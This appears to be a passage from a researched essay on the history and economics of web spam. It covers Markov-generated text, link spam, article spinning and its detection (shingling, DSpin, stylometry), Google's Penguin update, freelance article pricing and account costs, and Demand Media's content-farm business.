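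No single feature reliably identified much of the spam. Repetitive pages compress unusually well, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam, but few spam pages were that repetitive. The researchers also checked how often each three-word sequence occurred across the whole collection. Pages full of very rare sequences were more likely to be spam, as one would expect of random text. Pages full of very common sequences were also more likely to be spam, probably because some spam repeats the same phrases.

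Combining dozens of such features worked much better. A set of decision trees, each trained to concentrate on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages. Ntoulas and colleagues tested the trees on pages held back from training but taken from the same crawl, so spammers had no chance to adapt. They expected some loss of accuracy over time, but argued that detection didn't have to be perfect as long as it made effective spam more expensive than genuine content.

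### Relative entropy and the length of the context

An ordinary language model can detect Markov text by checking how probable each word is given the words before it. This method fails when the generator uses a longer context, because nearly every word it produces is then probable. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon looked instead for places where an earlier word should have determined the next one.

Their example is "bed and breakfast". Many words can follow "and", but "bed and" almost always leads to "breakfast". A generator that sees only "and" doesn't know this, and might well continue with "the". For a context h and a next word w, the researchers calculated

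PKL(h, w) = p(w|h) × log( p(w|h) / p(w|h′) )

Here p(w|h) is the probability of w after the full context h, and h′ is that context without its first word. PKL is high when that first word makes w much more likely. A word's penalty is the highest PKL of any word in that context minus the PKL of the word actually used. A text's score is the average of its words' penalties.

If "breakfast" follows "bed and" 80% of the time but follows "and" only 0.01% of the time overall, its PKL is 0.8 × log₂(8,000), or about 10.4. If "the" follows "bed and" 2% of the time and "and" 10% of the time overall, its PKL is slightly below zero. "Bed and breakfast" then gets no penalty, while "bed and the" gets a penalty of about 10.4.

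The next table shows how well detectors that examined runs of four words caught 2,000-word texts from generators trained on Wikipedia. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of fake texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were fake, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Words of context the generator used | Ordinary language model | Relative entropy, trained on Wikipedia | Relative entropy, trained on Google's counts of web phrases |
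|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Two | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Three | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The new measure helped a great deal against generators with two words of context, but much less against those with three. In general, it worked well only when the detector examined longer runs of words than the generator did, which takes far more data. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2011) later reported high accuracy against long-context generators too, especially after training on a large collection.

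Spammers weren't making full use of this advantage. When Lavergne and colleagues tested real text from the group of drug pages that included the one at Rennes, even the ordinary language model scored a perfect 1. A spammer with better software would also have needed an enormous sample of text to keep a long-context generator from copying recognisable phrases, a difficulty the experiment left out.

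### Ninety-two pages about loans

Four years later, stitched text was still common. For *Detecting Spam in Web Corpora* (2012), Baisa and Suchomel picked 200 pages containing the word "loan" from a May 2012 crawl. Six months later they could retrieve only 92, which they sorted by how well the text read.

| Text on the page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | 34 | 37.0% |
| Low-quality text, possibly from a content farm | 17 | 18.5% |
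| Slightly broken: stitched sentences or paragraphs | 9 | 9.8% |
| Broken: stitched sentences or phrases | 12 | 13.0% |
| Not fluent: stitched groups of three words | 13 | 14.1% |
| Good text with unrelated spam words woven in | 7 | 7.6% |

The researchers counted the last four groups, 44.5% of the pages, as spam. Only the 13 pages made of three-word pieces closely resemble the output of a short-context Markov generator. Most of the other spam used longer copied passages, which any spammer could have joined together a decade earlier.

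Baisa and Suchomel tried to detect sentences that a program had stitched together. They counted how often a sentence's word pairs, three-word runs, four-word runs and so on appeared in a collection of ordinary English. If a program had joined three-word runs, the total count should fall sharply at four words. Their best version classified just under 70% of paragraphs correctly, compared with 48.5% for calling everything spam. They had only 406 paragraphs for training and testing, labelled by a non-native speaker of English.

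The same crawl suggests that web spam had grown. "Loan" was seven times as frequent as in a similar crawl from 2008, and "viagra" was about a hundred times as frequent. But these crawls were made for language research and may include pages that never appear near the top of search results.

### Links, sign-ups and advertising money

Search engines could also judge a page by its links. TrustRank, one of the link-based methods Ntoulas and colleagues mention, starts from a set of pages known to be trustworthy and follows their links. Each page passes on part of its trust, divided among the pages it links to, so trust fades with distance from the starting set. Ten thousand spam pages that link to one another receive no trust unless a trusted site links to at least one of them.

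Spammers therefore tried to get their pages onto trusted sites. The page at Rennes belonged to a network spread across university and government websites, which Lavergne and colleagues thought was an attempt to deceive TrustRank. In *Spam Double-Funnel* (2007), Wang, Ma and colleagues found spam in search results 150 times under the US government aid agency's web address and 63 times under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's. Some spammers had used unprotected upload areas, and others had used pages that forward visitors to any address. These efforts suggest that links from ordinary spam pages had lost some of their value.

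Nofollow is a tag in a link's code, and the main search engines don't count links that carry it. Most blogging software added it automatically to links in comments, which should have removed the main reason to post spam links there. Yet Abu-Nimeh and Chen (2010), in *Proliferation and detection of blog spam*, found that more than 75% of about a million blog comments from June 2009 were spam. Readers could still click the links, and a spammer who posts automatically saves little by skipping the blogs that use the tag.

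A classifier that used only the words of a comment was right about 95% of the time. When Abu-Nimeh and Chen added the past record of the sender's name, email address and IP address, accuracy rose to almost 99%. One email address had posted from more than 100,000 IP addresses, but six blocks of IP addresses accounted for over half of the spam.

Differences between hosts are the best evidence that the spread of spam blogs depended on more than text. Spammers could use the same software anywhere, yet LiveJournal, the largest host in a collection of blogs from July 2005, had hardly any spam. Kolari found that 51% of the Blogspot blogs sending pings in January 2007 were spam. The hosts may have differed in their sign-up rules, their users and how well search engines ranked them. CAPTCHAs alone had clearly not protected Blogspot. Cheap web addresses also attracted spam. Registrars sold .info addresses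 at low prices, and 99.75% of the blogs using them were spam.

Wang and colleagues followed the advertising money behind spam pages and ignored the wording. Many of these pages redirected visitors to another site that showed them ads. The researchers extracted 72,239 ads from such pages and found that clicks on more than four-fifths of them passed through two blocks of internet addresses with the same registration record. Three advertising middlemen appeared in 59% of the chains they traced. Spammers could replace a page or a blog in moments, but far fewer companies were willing to buy their traffic. Email spammers similarly depended on a handful of banks.

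### How much of it people saw

Spam was much rarer in general search results than among pings. In September 2006, Wang and colleagues collected the top 50 results at three large search engines for 1,000 terms that spammers targeted heavily. Pages that sent visitors to known spam sites made up 11.6% of the results. The share was 30.8% for drugs and 27.5% for ringtones, but 2.7% for loans, insurance and other money terms. Blogspot pages accounted for about 22% of the spam. Weighting higher positions more heavily made no significant difference, so the spam wasn't confined to results that few people reach.

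They then took the 5,000 terms that attracted the most bids on one advertising network and kept the 1,000 with the most spam. The spam share for those 1,000 was 5.8%, so it must have been lower across all 5,000. One search engine had begun removing spam pages between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. The counts leave out spam pages that didn't redirect visitors, and they don't distinguish Markov text from copied text.

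People who clicked on these results often saw a page of advertisements instead of the generated text. Many pages used "cloaking", which means showing one version to the search engine and another to visitors.

Spam blogs could make money from even a small share of searches. Wilson Quarterly's *Splog Alert* reports that one partnership claimed to have earned $71,136.89 from spam blogs between August and October 2005. At five cents a click, that would have taken about 1.4 million clicks.

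## Article spinners

Copying an article from another site costs nothing, but search engines can recognise copies. Spinning is a way around this. A program makes many versions of one article by swapping words and phrases for listed alternatives. The sentences keep their original structure, so they usually make more sense than Markov text. The first spinning program to attract wide attention was ArticleBot, which appeared in 2004, according to Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning*.

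### How search engines find near-copies

Hashes, which mail providers used to recognise known spam, can also find exact copies of web pages, but they fail if a single letter changes. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) describes a way to find pages that are roughly the same. The method cuts each page into "shingles", overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. "A rose is a rose is a rose" has five four-word shingles, but only three different ones: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is".

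The similarity of two pages A and B is then

J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Here S(A) is the set of different shingles on page A. The top of the fraction is the number of shingles on both pages, and the bottom is the number on at least one. This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical pages and 0 for pages with no shingle in common. A 500-word article has 497 runs of four words. If someone copies it and changes one word in the middle, four of those runs change. The two versions then share 493 of 501 different shingles, so their similarity is 98%.

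Broder and colleagues tried the method on 30 million pages that the search engine AltaVista had collected in April 1996. Checking every page against every other would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons, so they kept only one shingle in 25 and compared only pages that shared at least one. This took about ten days of computer time. Using ten-word shingles and a threshold of 50% similarity, they found that 12.3 million of the pages had at least one copy or near-copy.

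Google's researchers later worked on a much larger scale. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared shingling with a newer method on 1.6 billion pages. The newer method reduces each page to a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the page does. Both methods were precise at finding near-copies on different sites, where a link spammer would put them. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) showed that the fingerprints also suited a collection of several billion pages.

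The Stanford NLP Group's *Near-duplicates and shingling* notes that, by some estimates, as many as 40% of web pages are duplicates, and that many of these are legitimate. Google (2008) explained that ordinary duplication is unlikely to bring a penalty, but that it tries to show searchers only one of several pages with the same text. A spammer who wanted a hundred pages to appear in search results therefore needed a hundred different texts.

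### Spintax

Spinning programs use a notation called "spintax", which lists the alternatives for a word in curly brackets, separated by vertical bars. Plagiarism Today gives this example:

The {cat|feline|kitty} {walked|strolled|wandered} into the {house|home|shelter}.

Each of the three sets of brackets offers three choices, so the line can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences. An article with twenty such sets has about 3.5 billion versions.

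"The cat walked into the house" has three four-word shingles, and all of them contain "walked", so changing only that word removes every four-word match. Of the 26 other sentences the line can produce, 22 share no shingle with this one.

The spacing of the changes matters more than their number. If a spammer changes a block of 125 words in the middle of a 500-word article, the two versions still have a similarity of 59%. If the spammer changes every fourth word instead, each run of four words contains a changed one, and the similarity is zero.

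*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, the program that search spammers recommended most often on their forums. The program generates spintax automatically from its own dictionary of synonyms, and the user chooses whether it tries to replace every word or one word in two, three or four. The manual recommends at least one in four. According to the manual, plagiarism checkers such as CopyScape look for runs of at least four words, because shorter runs produce too many false matches.

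The program changes fewer words than its setting suggests, partly because the original word normally remains one of the choices. When Zhang and colleagues set it to spin one word in four, with at most three synonyms for each, 84% of the words in the spun articles also occurred in the original.

### What a spun article cost

A spammer could also pay people to reword articles by hand. Zhang and colleagues found such jobs on Freelancer.com at $2 to $8 an hour. If a worker rewords two articles an hour, each article costs between $1 and $4. On Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, they found an offer to spin 500 articles automatically and post them for $5, or one cent each. The Best Spinner cost $77 a year, so a spammer who used it for 500 articles a week would pay about 0.3 cents for each.

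Prices had been falling for years. ArticleBot's full package cost $100 a month in mid-2005, $60 by late 2006 and $40 by late 2007, according to Plagiarism Today. When it closed in 2010, it cost a one-time fee of $30. Spammers were keen on spinning throughout this period, so competition between sellers explains the falling prices better than a lack of buyers does.

Software thus made a reworded article at least a hundred times cheaper. But link spammers could already copy an article exactly for free, so a spinner helped them only to the extent that search engines gave less weight to exact copies.

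The penny charged on Fiverr also covered posting, so distribution had become very cheap for spammers who didn't mind where their articles ended up. In the campaigns Zhang and colleagues describe, a program such as SEnuke or XRumer took an article from an online article directory, often on a subject unrelated to the site being promoted, and passed it to the spinner, which could check its output against CopyScape. The program then posted the spun versions, each with a link to the promoted site, on hundreds of sites. It posted them through intermediary computers to hide the spammer's address. Other sellers supplied lists of sites to target.

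In one campaign, spammers posted English articles on German and Japanese wikis. The articles linked to a blog post about digital cameras, which linked to adult webcam sites.

### Matching the words that never change

A spinner can replace only words that its dictionary contains. Zhang and colleagues realised that words missing from the dictionary would be the same in every version of an article, so a search engine could compare articles using only those words.

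The researchers first needed the synonym dictionary used by The Best Spinner, which downloaded the latest copy each time it started and stored it encrypted. They converted the program back into readable code, worked out how it requested and decrypted the file, and then downloaded and decrypted a copy themselves. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 groups.

Their detector, also called DSpin, removes every word or phrase that appears in the dictionary and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the remaining words, which are presumably mostly names, numbers and unusual terms. On average, only 6% of a page's words remain, or about 30 in a 500-word article. DSpin treats two pages as a likely match if their similarity is at least 75%, so two pages with 30 remaining words each must share at least 26 of them.

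To compare this method with others, the researchers took a 482-word article about mobile advertising and spun it five times at each of 16 settings. They used five unrelated articles as a control.

| What the method compares | Similarity of articles spun from the same source | Similarity of unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word shingles | 21–61% | 20% |
| The sequence of nouns, verbs and so on in each sentence | 21–39% | 20% |
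| Words that are not in the dictionary | 75–98% | 28% |
| Words that are in the dictionary, with synonyms counted as matches | 77–93% | 59% |

Measured by shingles, the most heavily spun articles were barely more alike than unrelated ones. A similarity of 20% seems high for unrelated articles, and may come from text that the directory put on every page. A 50% threshold would have caught only some of the lightest spinning, and the ten-word shingles that Broder and colleagues used would have done worse, because a longer run is more likely to contain a changed word. Comparing the unchanged words clearly separated spun articles from unrelated ones, with spun articles scoring 87% or more at the settings that the manual recommends.

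Relying on so few words can make two unrelated pages look alike if both contain the same symbols or foreign phrases, since these aren't in the dictionary. DSpin therefore checks each likely match again using the words that are in the dictionary. It counts two words as matching if they are the same, if one is a synonym of the other, or if one is a synonym of a synonym of the other. This check is too slow to run on every pair of pages. It also leaves less room for error, because unrelated articles score 59% and the threshold for a match is 70%. In a test on 30 articles spun 20 times each, the unchanged words alone were enough to match all 600 versions to their sources.

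### What spammers posted on open wikis

To find real spun articles, Zhang and colleagues paid someone on Fiverr for more than 15,000 "legitimate" backlinks. The most useful pages on the list the seller returned were on wikis that anyone could edit. The researchers identified 797 such wikis and collected recent posts from them every hour during December 2012, for a total of 37 million pages. For the analysis, they used one collection from each day, or 1.23 million pages, and removed those that were empty, very short, full of links or not in English.

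| Pages left after filtering | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spun articles | 225,070 | 35.6% |
| Exact copies of another page | 205,085 | 32.4% |
| Everything else | 202,811 | 32.0% |

If one leaves out the exact copies, about 52% of the remaining pages were spun.

The researchers also examined about a million articles posted between January 2012 and May 2013 on GoArticles, a large article directory. Search engines counted its links, which attracted spammers, but it was supposed to reject copied and spun articles. After removing exact copies, DSpin identified 71,876 spun articles, or about 7%. The comparable figure for the wikis, also excluding copies, was 52%. The directory's screening may explain the difference, although GoArticles also had many genuine authors and the abused wikis had few.

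Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole web. The researchers found the wikis by buying spam, and they chose GoArticles partly because spammers discussed it. They also did not measure how often the pages appeared in search results or whether the links raised anyone's ranking.

DSpin's matches seem sound, since Zhang and colleagues inspected pairs of pages from its groups and found none that were unrelated. But 27 of the 72 pairs from the wikis were mostly the same text with a different title or footer. If the same proportion held for all the pages that DSpin classed as spun, about 22% of the filtered wiki pages would have been spun and about 46% would have been copies or near-copies. A small sample of groups can't establish this, because groups varied greatly in size, but it suggests that DSpin's figure of 35.6% for spun pages is too high.

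Spammers made little use of the billions of versions available to them. Four-fifths of the groups of spun wiki pages had nine pages or fewer, and four-fifths of those on GoArticles had only two. The wiki groups must have been larger than this, since the analysis covered about a thirtieth of the pages collected. Most wiki campaigns were also brief. Among the pages with a readable date, nearly three-quarters of the groups went up within a single day.

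Larger campaigns were easier to detect from their links than from their wording. The number of different domains linked to averaged 56% of the number of pages in groups of fewer than 100 pages, and 16% in larger groups. A spammer can reword an article for every page, but the client usually has only a few sites to promote.

Some of the articles probably came from GoArticles. In 229 groups that included both GoArticles and wiki pages, there was typically one GoArticles page and about 30 wiki pages. In these groups, 92% of the wiki pages appeared after the GoArticles page, often weeks or months later.

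### Why so many spammers posted exact copies

Users of spammers' forums advised against posting the same article twice, and software that reworded each copy cost $77 a year. Yet almost a third of the filtered wiki pages were exact copies. Some may have been repeats of a spun version, so the spammers may still have used a spinner, but they often skipped the trivial extra step of making each post different.

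One possible reason is that copies worked well enough. A page that exists only to carry a link doesn't need to appear in search results, so a spammer may not care if Google shows searchers another copy instead. The spammer needs Google to count the link, and could not have learned much from Google's 2008 explanation about whether it would.

Another reason is that the people who posted the articles didn't lose money when the articles failed. The researchers' own purchase came with a list of addresses as proof of delivery. A buyer can check that the links exist but will struggle to tell whether they affect a site's ranking, especially if the site changes in other ways at the same time. A seller paid by the link has little reason to spend even a few minutes improving the text.

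Either way, the cost of text did not limit these spammers. They already ignored a nearly free way to improve their text, so making it even cheaper or better would have made no difference to them. Other spammers did spin their text, so there was also demand for text that looked new. The wiki data isn't enough to tell which group got better results.

### Detecting spun text without the dictionary

Spinning companies could have responded to DSpin by changing their dictionaries often, but 94% of The Best Spinner's dictionary was the same after 138 days. A company could also have kept the dictionary on its own servers so that nobody could download it. Zhang and colleagues argued that a defender could still submit articles and see which words never changed, much as researchers had recovered botnets' spam templates from their output.

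In *Accurate Detection of Automatically Spun Content via Stylometric Analysis*, Shahid, Farooqi and colleagues (2017) detected spun articles without needing a dictionary. Stylometry measures writing style, such as word length or how often small words like "of" occur. A program that swaps words without understanding them disturbs these patterns. They reported that their method could accurately tell whether a document was spun and identify the article it came from. They tested it on documents from one popular spinner, so the result may not carry over to programs that rewrite text differently.

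Later work by two members of that group gives some reason for doubt. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) studied programs that disguise a text's author by replacing words, simplifying sentences or changing punctuation. Like commercial spinners, these programs alter a human text and keep much of it. A stylometric detector similar to the 2017 one did poorly, with F-measures between 0.49 and 0.71 on four sets of documents.

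Detectors based on neural language models did much better, with best scores between 0.77 and 0.95. Like the simpler language models that caught Markov text, they look for improbable words. A substituted word is often a reasonable synonym that nobody would use in that place. *Tortured phrases* (2021), a study of spun scientific papers, reports that Spinbot, a free online spinner, turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". A thesaurus may list each replacement as a synonym, but a language model will rate the new phrase as very improbable.

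The improvement came when language models could recognise fluent text better than spinners could produce it. All these methods rely on word choice, so they would have less evidence if a program could choose synonyms that fit the context.

### Penguin and the value of a link

Search engines could also attack spinning by making the links worthless, whatever the quality of the articles. On 19 March 2012, Google removed most of BuildMyRank, a blog network that existed to supply links, from its search index. Search Engine Land's *Google Eliminates Another Link Network, BuildMyRank.com* reports that the network's managers decided to shut it down immediately.

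In April 2012, Google announced a broader ranking change, later known as Penguin, that demoted sites it believed were using spam techniques (Google, 2012). One of its examples was a page with links unrelated to its subject and text "spun" beyond recognition. Google expected ordinary users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English searches and 5% of Polish ones, where spam was heavier. Panda, its 2011 change aimed at low-quality sites, had significantly affected about 12% of searches.

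Google didn't disclose which signals Penguin used, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on links and how much on wording. The example suggests that it used both. A link to an unrelated site is suspicious however well the article reads, so it remains a useful signal when spammers buy better software.

Google changed Penguin again in 2016. It had previously updated the list of affected sites only from time to time, so a site that removed its bad links could wait a long while to recover. *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (Illyes, 2016) announced that Google would now update the data continuously, and that Penguin would devalue spam instead of lowering the ranking of a whole site. If this works as described, a spammer's links no longer bring the client much risk, but they don't bring any benefit either, so a page that carries them loses money even if its text is free.

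According to Plagiarism Today, spinning flourished from mid-2005 to the end of 2010, and Panda and Penguin then made it ineffective for gaining search traffic. Search marketing sites praised the technique in January 2011, but by December they were explaining why it was a bad idea. But Zhang and colleagues found large numbers of spun articles in the wiki pages they collected for DSpin in December 2012, almost two years after Panda and eight months after Penguin.

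Spinning may have stopped working for most clients before sellers stopped offering it, since posting another article cost sellers only a cent and some buyers didn't know it no longer worked. The links may also have still worked in some cases. A single month of data can't show whether the volume fell afterwards, and Google's announcements describe what it intended but don't measure what spammers did next. The evidence for a decline is therefore mostly that search marketers changed their advice.

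Students also used spinning programs, to hide copied essays from plagiarism checkers, which compare texts much as search engines do but have no links to examine. By 2021 Spinbot would rewrite up to 10,000 characters at a time for free, or without advertisements for $75 a year. *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023) reports that one checker, Turnitin, could still match 31% of the copied text after spinning with Spinbot, and 50% or 74% after spinning with SpinnerChief, depending on the version of its output. Text spun with Spinbot reliably got past another checker, PlagScan.

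A teacher who reads the essay can spot spun text more easily. Plagiarism Today, whose author does paid work for Turnitin, mentions a student's paper on George Orwell's *1984* in which "Big Brother is watching you" had become "Enormous Sibling is viewing you."

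## Cheap human writers: freelance articles and Demand Media

Spun articles cost almost nothing, but they read badly. Anyone who wanted many articles in normal English had to hire writers, and by 2007 writers on freelance sites would produce them for a few dollars each. Link spammers bought these articles to put links in. Demand Media, the best-known content farm, bought them to run advertisements alongside, and in January 2011 its stock market value was higher than that of the New York Times Company.

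### Articles on Freelancer.com

Motoyama and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com between February 2004 and April 2011. They read a random sample of 2,000 and found that 29.2% involved some abuse of web services. Articles meant to raise a site's search ranking were by far the largest group. The study describes them as over 10% of all jobs, but its counts are slightly lower, at 9.8% of the sample and 8.7% (72,912 jobs) of the whole collection, which was sorted by software. Some of the buyers were probably ordinary website owners, since paying for an article about skin cream isn't abuse in itself.

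Buyers usually wanted 10 to 50 articles at a time, each 250 to 500 words long, on a set topic and in correct English. One buyer asked for 60 articles on male enhancement and ruled out spinning. Demand peaked in August 2010 at nearly 3,000 article jobs, but buyers offered $2 to $4 an article throughout the four years. When the researchers advertised an article-writing job, 23 bidders named a price, typically $3 for 500 words.

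The number of writers grew along with the number of buyers, which helps explain the steady price. In 2010 Freelancer.com gained about 15,000 new bidders and 5,000 new buyers a month. About 39% of the people bidding for abusive jobs of all kinds said they were in India, and 12% said they were in the United States. The price data begin in 2007, so they don't cover what writers charged before freelance sites made them compete with writers worldwide.

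Motoyama and colleagues took the growth in demand as strong evidence that the articles worked, which seems too confident. The whole site was growing in those years, and article buyers, like link buyers, have trouble telling whether what they buy affects a site's ranking.

### What three dollars bought

To see how good the articles were, the researchers hired ten writers to write six articles each about skin care products. Each article had to be original enough to pass CopyScape, be at least 400 words long, and contain the chosen search phrases at a density of at least 2%.

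Only one writer, in Kenya, met all the requirements in all six articles. Four others missed the keyword target once, and a writer in India missed it every time. Between 33 and 35 of the 60 articles passed every check, so a buyer who paid $3 for each and threw away the failures would have spent about $5.30 per usable article. Most of the failures were easy to fix by adding a few more mentions of "dry skin moisturizer". Only two articles failed CopyScape, both by the same writer.

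The researchers found the articles understandable and on topic. They also calculated a reading level from word and sentence length. The writers' averages ranged from 7th to 11th grade in American schools. Skin care articles from the magazine *Cosmopolitan* scored about 8 and Wikipedia's about 12. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the advice, but a search engine using such measures would have struggled to distinguish these articles from better-paid work.

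The researchers also had a freelancer reword the conclusion of their own paper and printed the result in place of the original. It reads fairly smoothly, but the meaning shifted slightly. The researchers had warned of attackers with versatile, inexpensive labour, while the freelancer's version gave the attackers "a workforce of virtually unlimited knowledge".

### Why buyers paid for people

Spammers paid people to write articles even though they had software that could write and post them. Motoyama and colleagues argue that search engines had learned to detect machine-written articles, and that this created the demand for human writers. They didn't test the idea directly, but the job advertisements support it. Many buyers required articles to pass CopyScape, and some wanted rewriting that went beyond swapping synonyms or moving sentences around.

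If the explanation is right, text-based defences had made text much more expensive for these buyers. A spun article cost between 0.3 and 1 cent, so a $3 article cost 300 to 1,000 times as much. Enough buyers paid this to make article writing the most popular abusive job on the site. Others kept using spinning, as the wiki spam of 2012 shows, and some combined the two methods. One buyer offered $1.50 for an article written in spintax by a person. Having a person choose the alternatives would probably have made the results harder for DSpin to detect.

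Text was a substantial cost for link spammers who hired writers. A link in a forum cost about 50 cents and one on a blog about 30 cents, according to the bids the researchers received. Links on popular pages cost more. Buyers offered nearly $5 for a link from a page with a PageRank of 4, on Google's popularity scale of 0 to 10, and one offered over $25 for a link from a page ranked 8. A $3 article therefore often cost more than a cheap link but less than a link on a popular page. Cheap, fluent machine text would have saved these spammers far more than it could have saved email spammers.

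### What an account cost

Posting articles, comments or advertisements usually requires accounts, and the same study shows what it cost to get past the checks on them.

| What the abuser bought | Price of one |
|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA solved by a person | 0.1 cents |
| A Hotmail account | 0.7 cents |
| A Gmail or Facebook account | 7 cents |
| A Gmail account verified by phone | about 25 cents |
| A Craigslist account verified by phone | $2 to $5 |

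CAPTCHAs barely raised spammers' costs. A person can solve one in a few seconds, and businesses that sold this service could solve a million a day at $1 per 1,000. Phone checks raised costs more because they required a working number, and most sites refused internet phone numbers, which are easier to get in bulk. When Gmail introduced phone checks, the price of its accounts on underground forums rose to ten times that of other webmail accounts.

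Craigslist, the classified advertising site, introduced phone checks for erotic services in March 2008 and for some other sections in May. Buyers soon began posting requests for verified Craigslist accounts, and these made up about two-thirds of all requests for verified accounts. Their offers reached $4 by the end of 2008, settled at around $2, and briefly passed $5 in October 2009. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that the checks had made abusing Craigslist accounts extremely expensive.

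Yet demand for people to post Craigslist advertisements kept rising after phone checks began. The price buyers offered per advertisement stayed about the same until mid-2009, then nearly quadrupled within a year, so many advertisers evidently still found the site worth the money. How much a phone check adds to the cost of each advertisement depends on how long the account lasts. If a $4 account can post 40 advertisements before Craigslist closes it, the check adds 10 cents to each, but if it can post only two, the check adds $2. Phone checks therefore work best alongside limits on posting and quick removal of abusive accounts. They also inconvenience honest users, so sites don't require them everywhere.

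The researchers bought 500 webmail accounts with the provider's permission and asked the provider how the seller had created them. The seller had registered one every 2.8 seconds on average, and 81% of the IP addresses used were already on a public blacklist. A cheaper check on where registrations came from might have stopped many of these accounts.

A better text generator wouldn't make any of these accounts cheaper. Software that could solve CAPTCHAs would remove even the tenth of a cent, and the researchers believed that the seller of the 500 accounts was already using such software.

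### How Demand Media chose its subjects

Demand Media started in 2006 by buying eHow, a site of how-to articles, and eNom, a seller of internet domain names. To attract visitors, it used data on what people searched for to decide what to publish.

MediaPost's *Is Media A Slave To Search Algorithms?* describes a Demand Media program that combined search terms, the words advertisers were bidding on, and what other media had already published. Some of the search data came from the company's own logs, and it bought the rest in bulk from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms, according to Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*. The question in that title would be too narrow for most newspapers, but ads shown to a small number of readers can cover the cost of a cheap article if advertisers want to reach them.

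Demand Media estimated the revenue from each article before anyone wrote it (Poynter, 2009). Freelancers checked the proposed titles, and writers picked from an online list. Pay was $5 to $15 an article according to Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010), and often about $15 according to Nieman Lab. Articles then went through copy editing, fact checking, reference checking and an automated plagiarism check, according to Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to American regulators.

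One writer, in the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), compared the job to working at McDonald's but found it "weirdly addictive". Most of the other writers can't have relied on it for a living. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* calculated that the average freelancer produced about half a piece a day, and said many of the company's 10,000 or more freelancers were probably inactive.

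The company treated each batch of articles as an investment and calculated its internal rate of return. This is the rate r that satisfies

C = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C is what the batch cost to produce, and R₁, R₂ and so on are its advertising revenue in each year, minus some direct running costs. If an article costs $20 and earns $19 in its first year and $20 in its second, r is about 58%. Demand reported this return for the articles eHow published in the third quarter of 2008, according to Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010). But the company chose which quarter to publicise, and the calculation leaves out overheads such as its head office.

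An article could pay for itself with few readers. In 2010 Demand earned $13.45 per thousand page views on its own sites, or about 1.3 cents a view. At that rate, it recovered a $15 writing fee after about 1,100 views. Demand expected an article to remain useful for about five years, so each article needed less than one view a day to cover the fee.

### What the filings show

Press reports of Demand Media's output varied widely. In 2009 MediaPost reported that the company was publishing 4,000 videos and stories a day and expected to reach a million items a month by the next summer. Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reported that the company's filing for a stock market listing that summer put output at 5,700 pieces a day, or about 170,000 a month, roughly a sixth of the forecast.

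An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011) said Demand Media wrote two million articles in a year. That matches the filing's figure of 5,700 a day, although the filing also counts videos. The analyst's number is harder to reconcile with the growth of eHow, where the company published most of its work. MediaShift's *Your guide to next generation content farms* (2010) put eHow's library at 2 million pieces, and the annual report for 2011 put it at over 3 million articles and 160,000 videos. The library thus grew by little more than a million pieces in about a year and a half. Later cuts in production and the removal of old articles may explain some of the gap.

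Press figures on Demand Media's finances also need care. Fortune attributed $253 million in 2010 revenue to the article business, but that was the whole company's revenue, and $100 million of it came from domain names. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011) reported a net loss of $30 million for 2009, while the company's audited loss was $22.5 million.

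| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from content and media | $107.7 million | $152.9 million | $205.5 million |
| Revenue from domain names | $90.7 million | $100.0 million | $119.4 million |
| Net loss | $22.5 million | $5.3 million | $18.5 million |
| Pages viewed on its own sites | 6.8 billion | 8.2 billion | 10.4 billion |

CBS News divided Demand Media's 2009 content revenue by two million pieces and got $54 a year per piece. That is probably too high for a typical article, because the total includes revenue from advertisements on other companies' sites and on empty domains. In 2010 eHow brought in $63 million, about a quarter of all revenue, or about $32 for each of its two million pieces. Even that is several times what many of the writers received per piece.

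Demand still lost money every year from 2007 to 2011, and its accounting made the losses look smaller by spreading the cost of each article over about five years, as long as it expected the article to earn money. Fortune reported in December 2010 that no other online media company seemed to do this, and that regulators had decided to look into it.

Demand Media's shares rose 33% on their first day of trading in January 2011, which valued the company at nearly $1.9 billion, compared with $1.56 billion for the New York Times Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011).

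### Were the articles any use?

Critics easily found bad articles. Fortune reported that Google's top result for "how to roast a chicken" was an eHow recipe that one venture capitalist called "absolutely useless". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, ranked a recipe from the food site Epicurious first. Other eHow articles explained how to put on a Speedo or pour a glass of water.

The defence was that people really did search for these things. Demand's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, said the company filled gaps in Google's index where good material was missing. An editor at Search Engine Land had used eHow to connect an unfamiliar wireless router to his parents' computer. Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* discusses the more worrying possibility that many readers want only "good-enough" articles, in which case expensive journalism would lose its market even if nobody were deceived.

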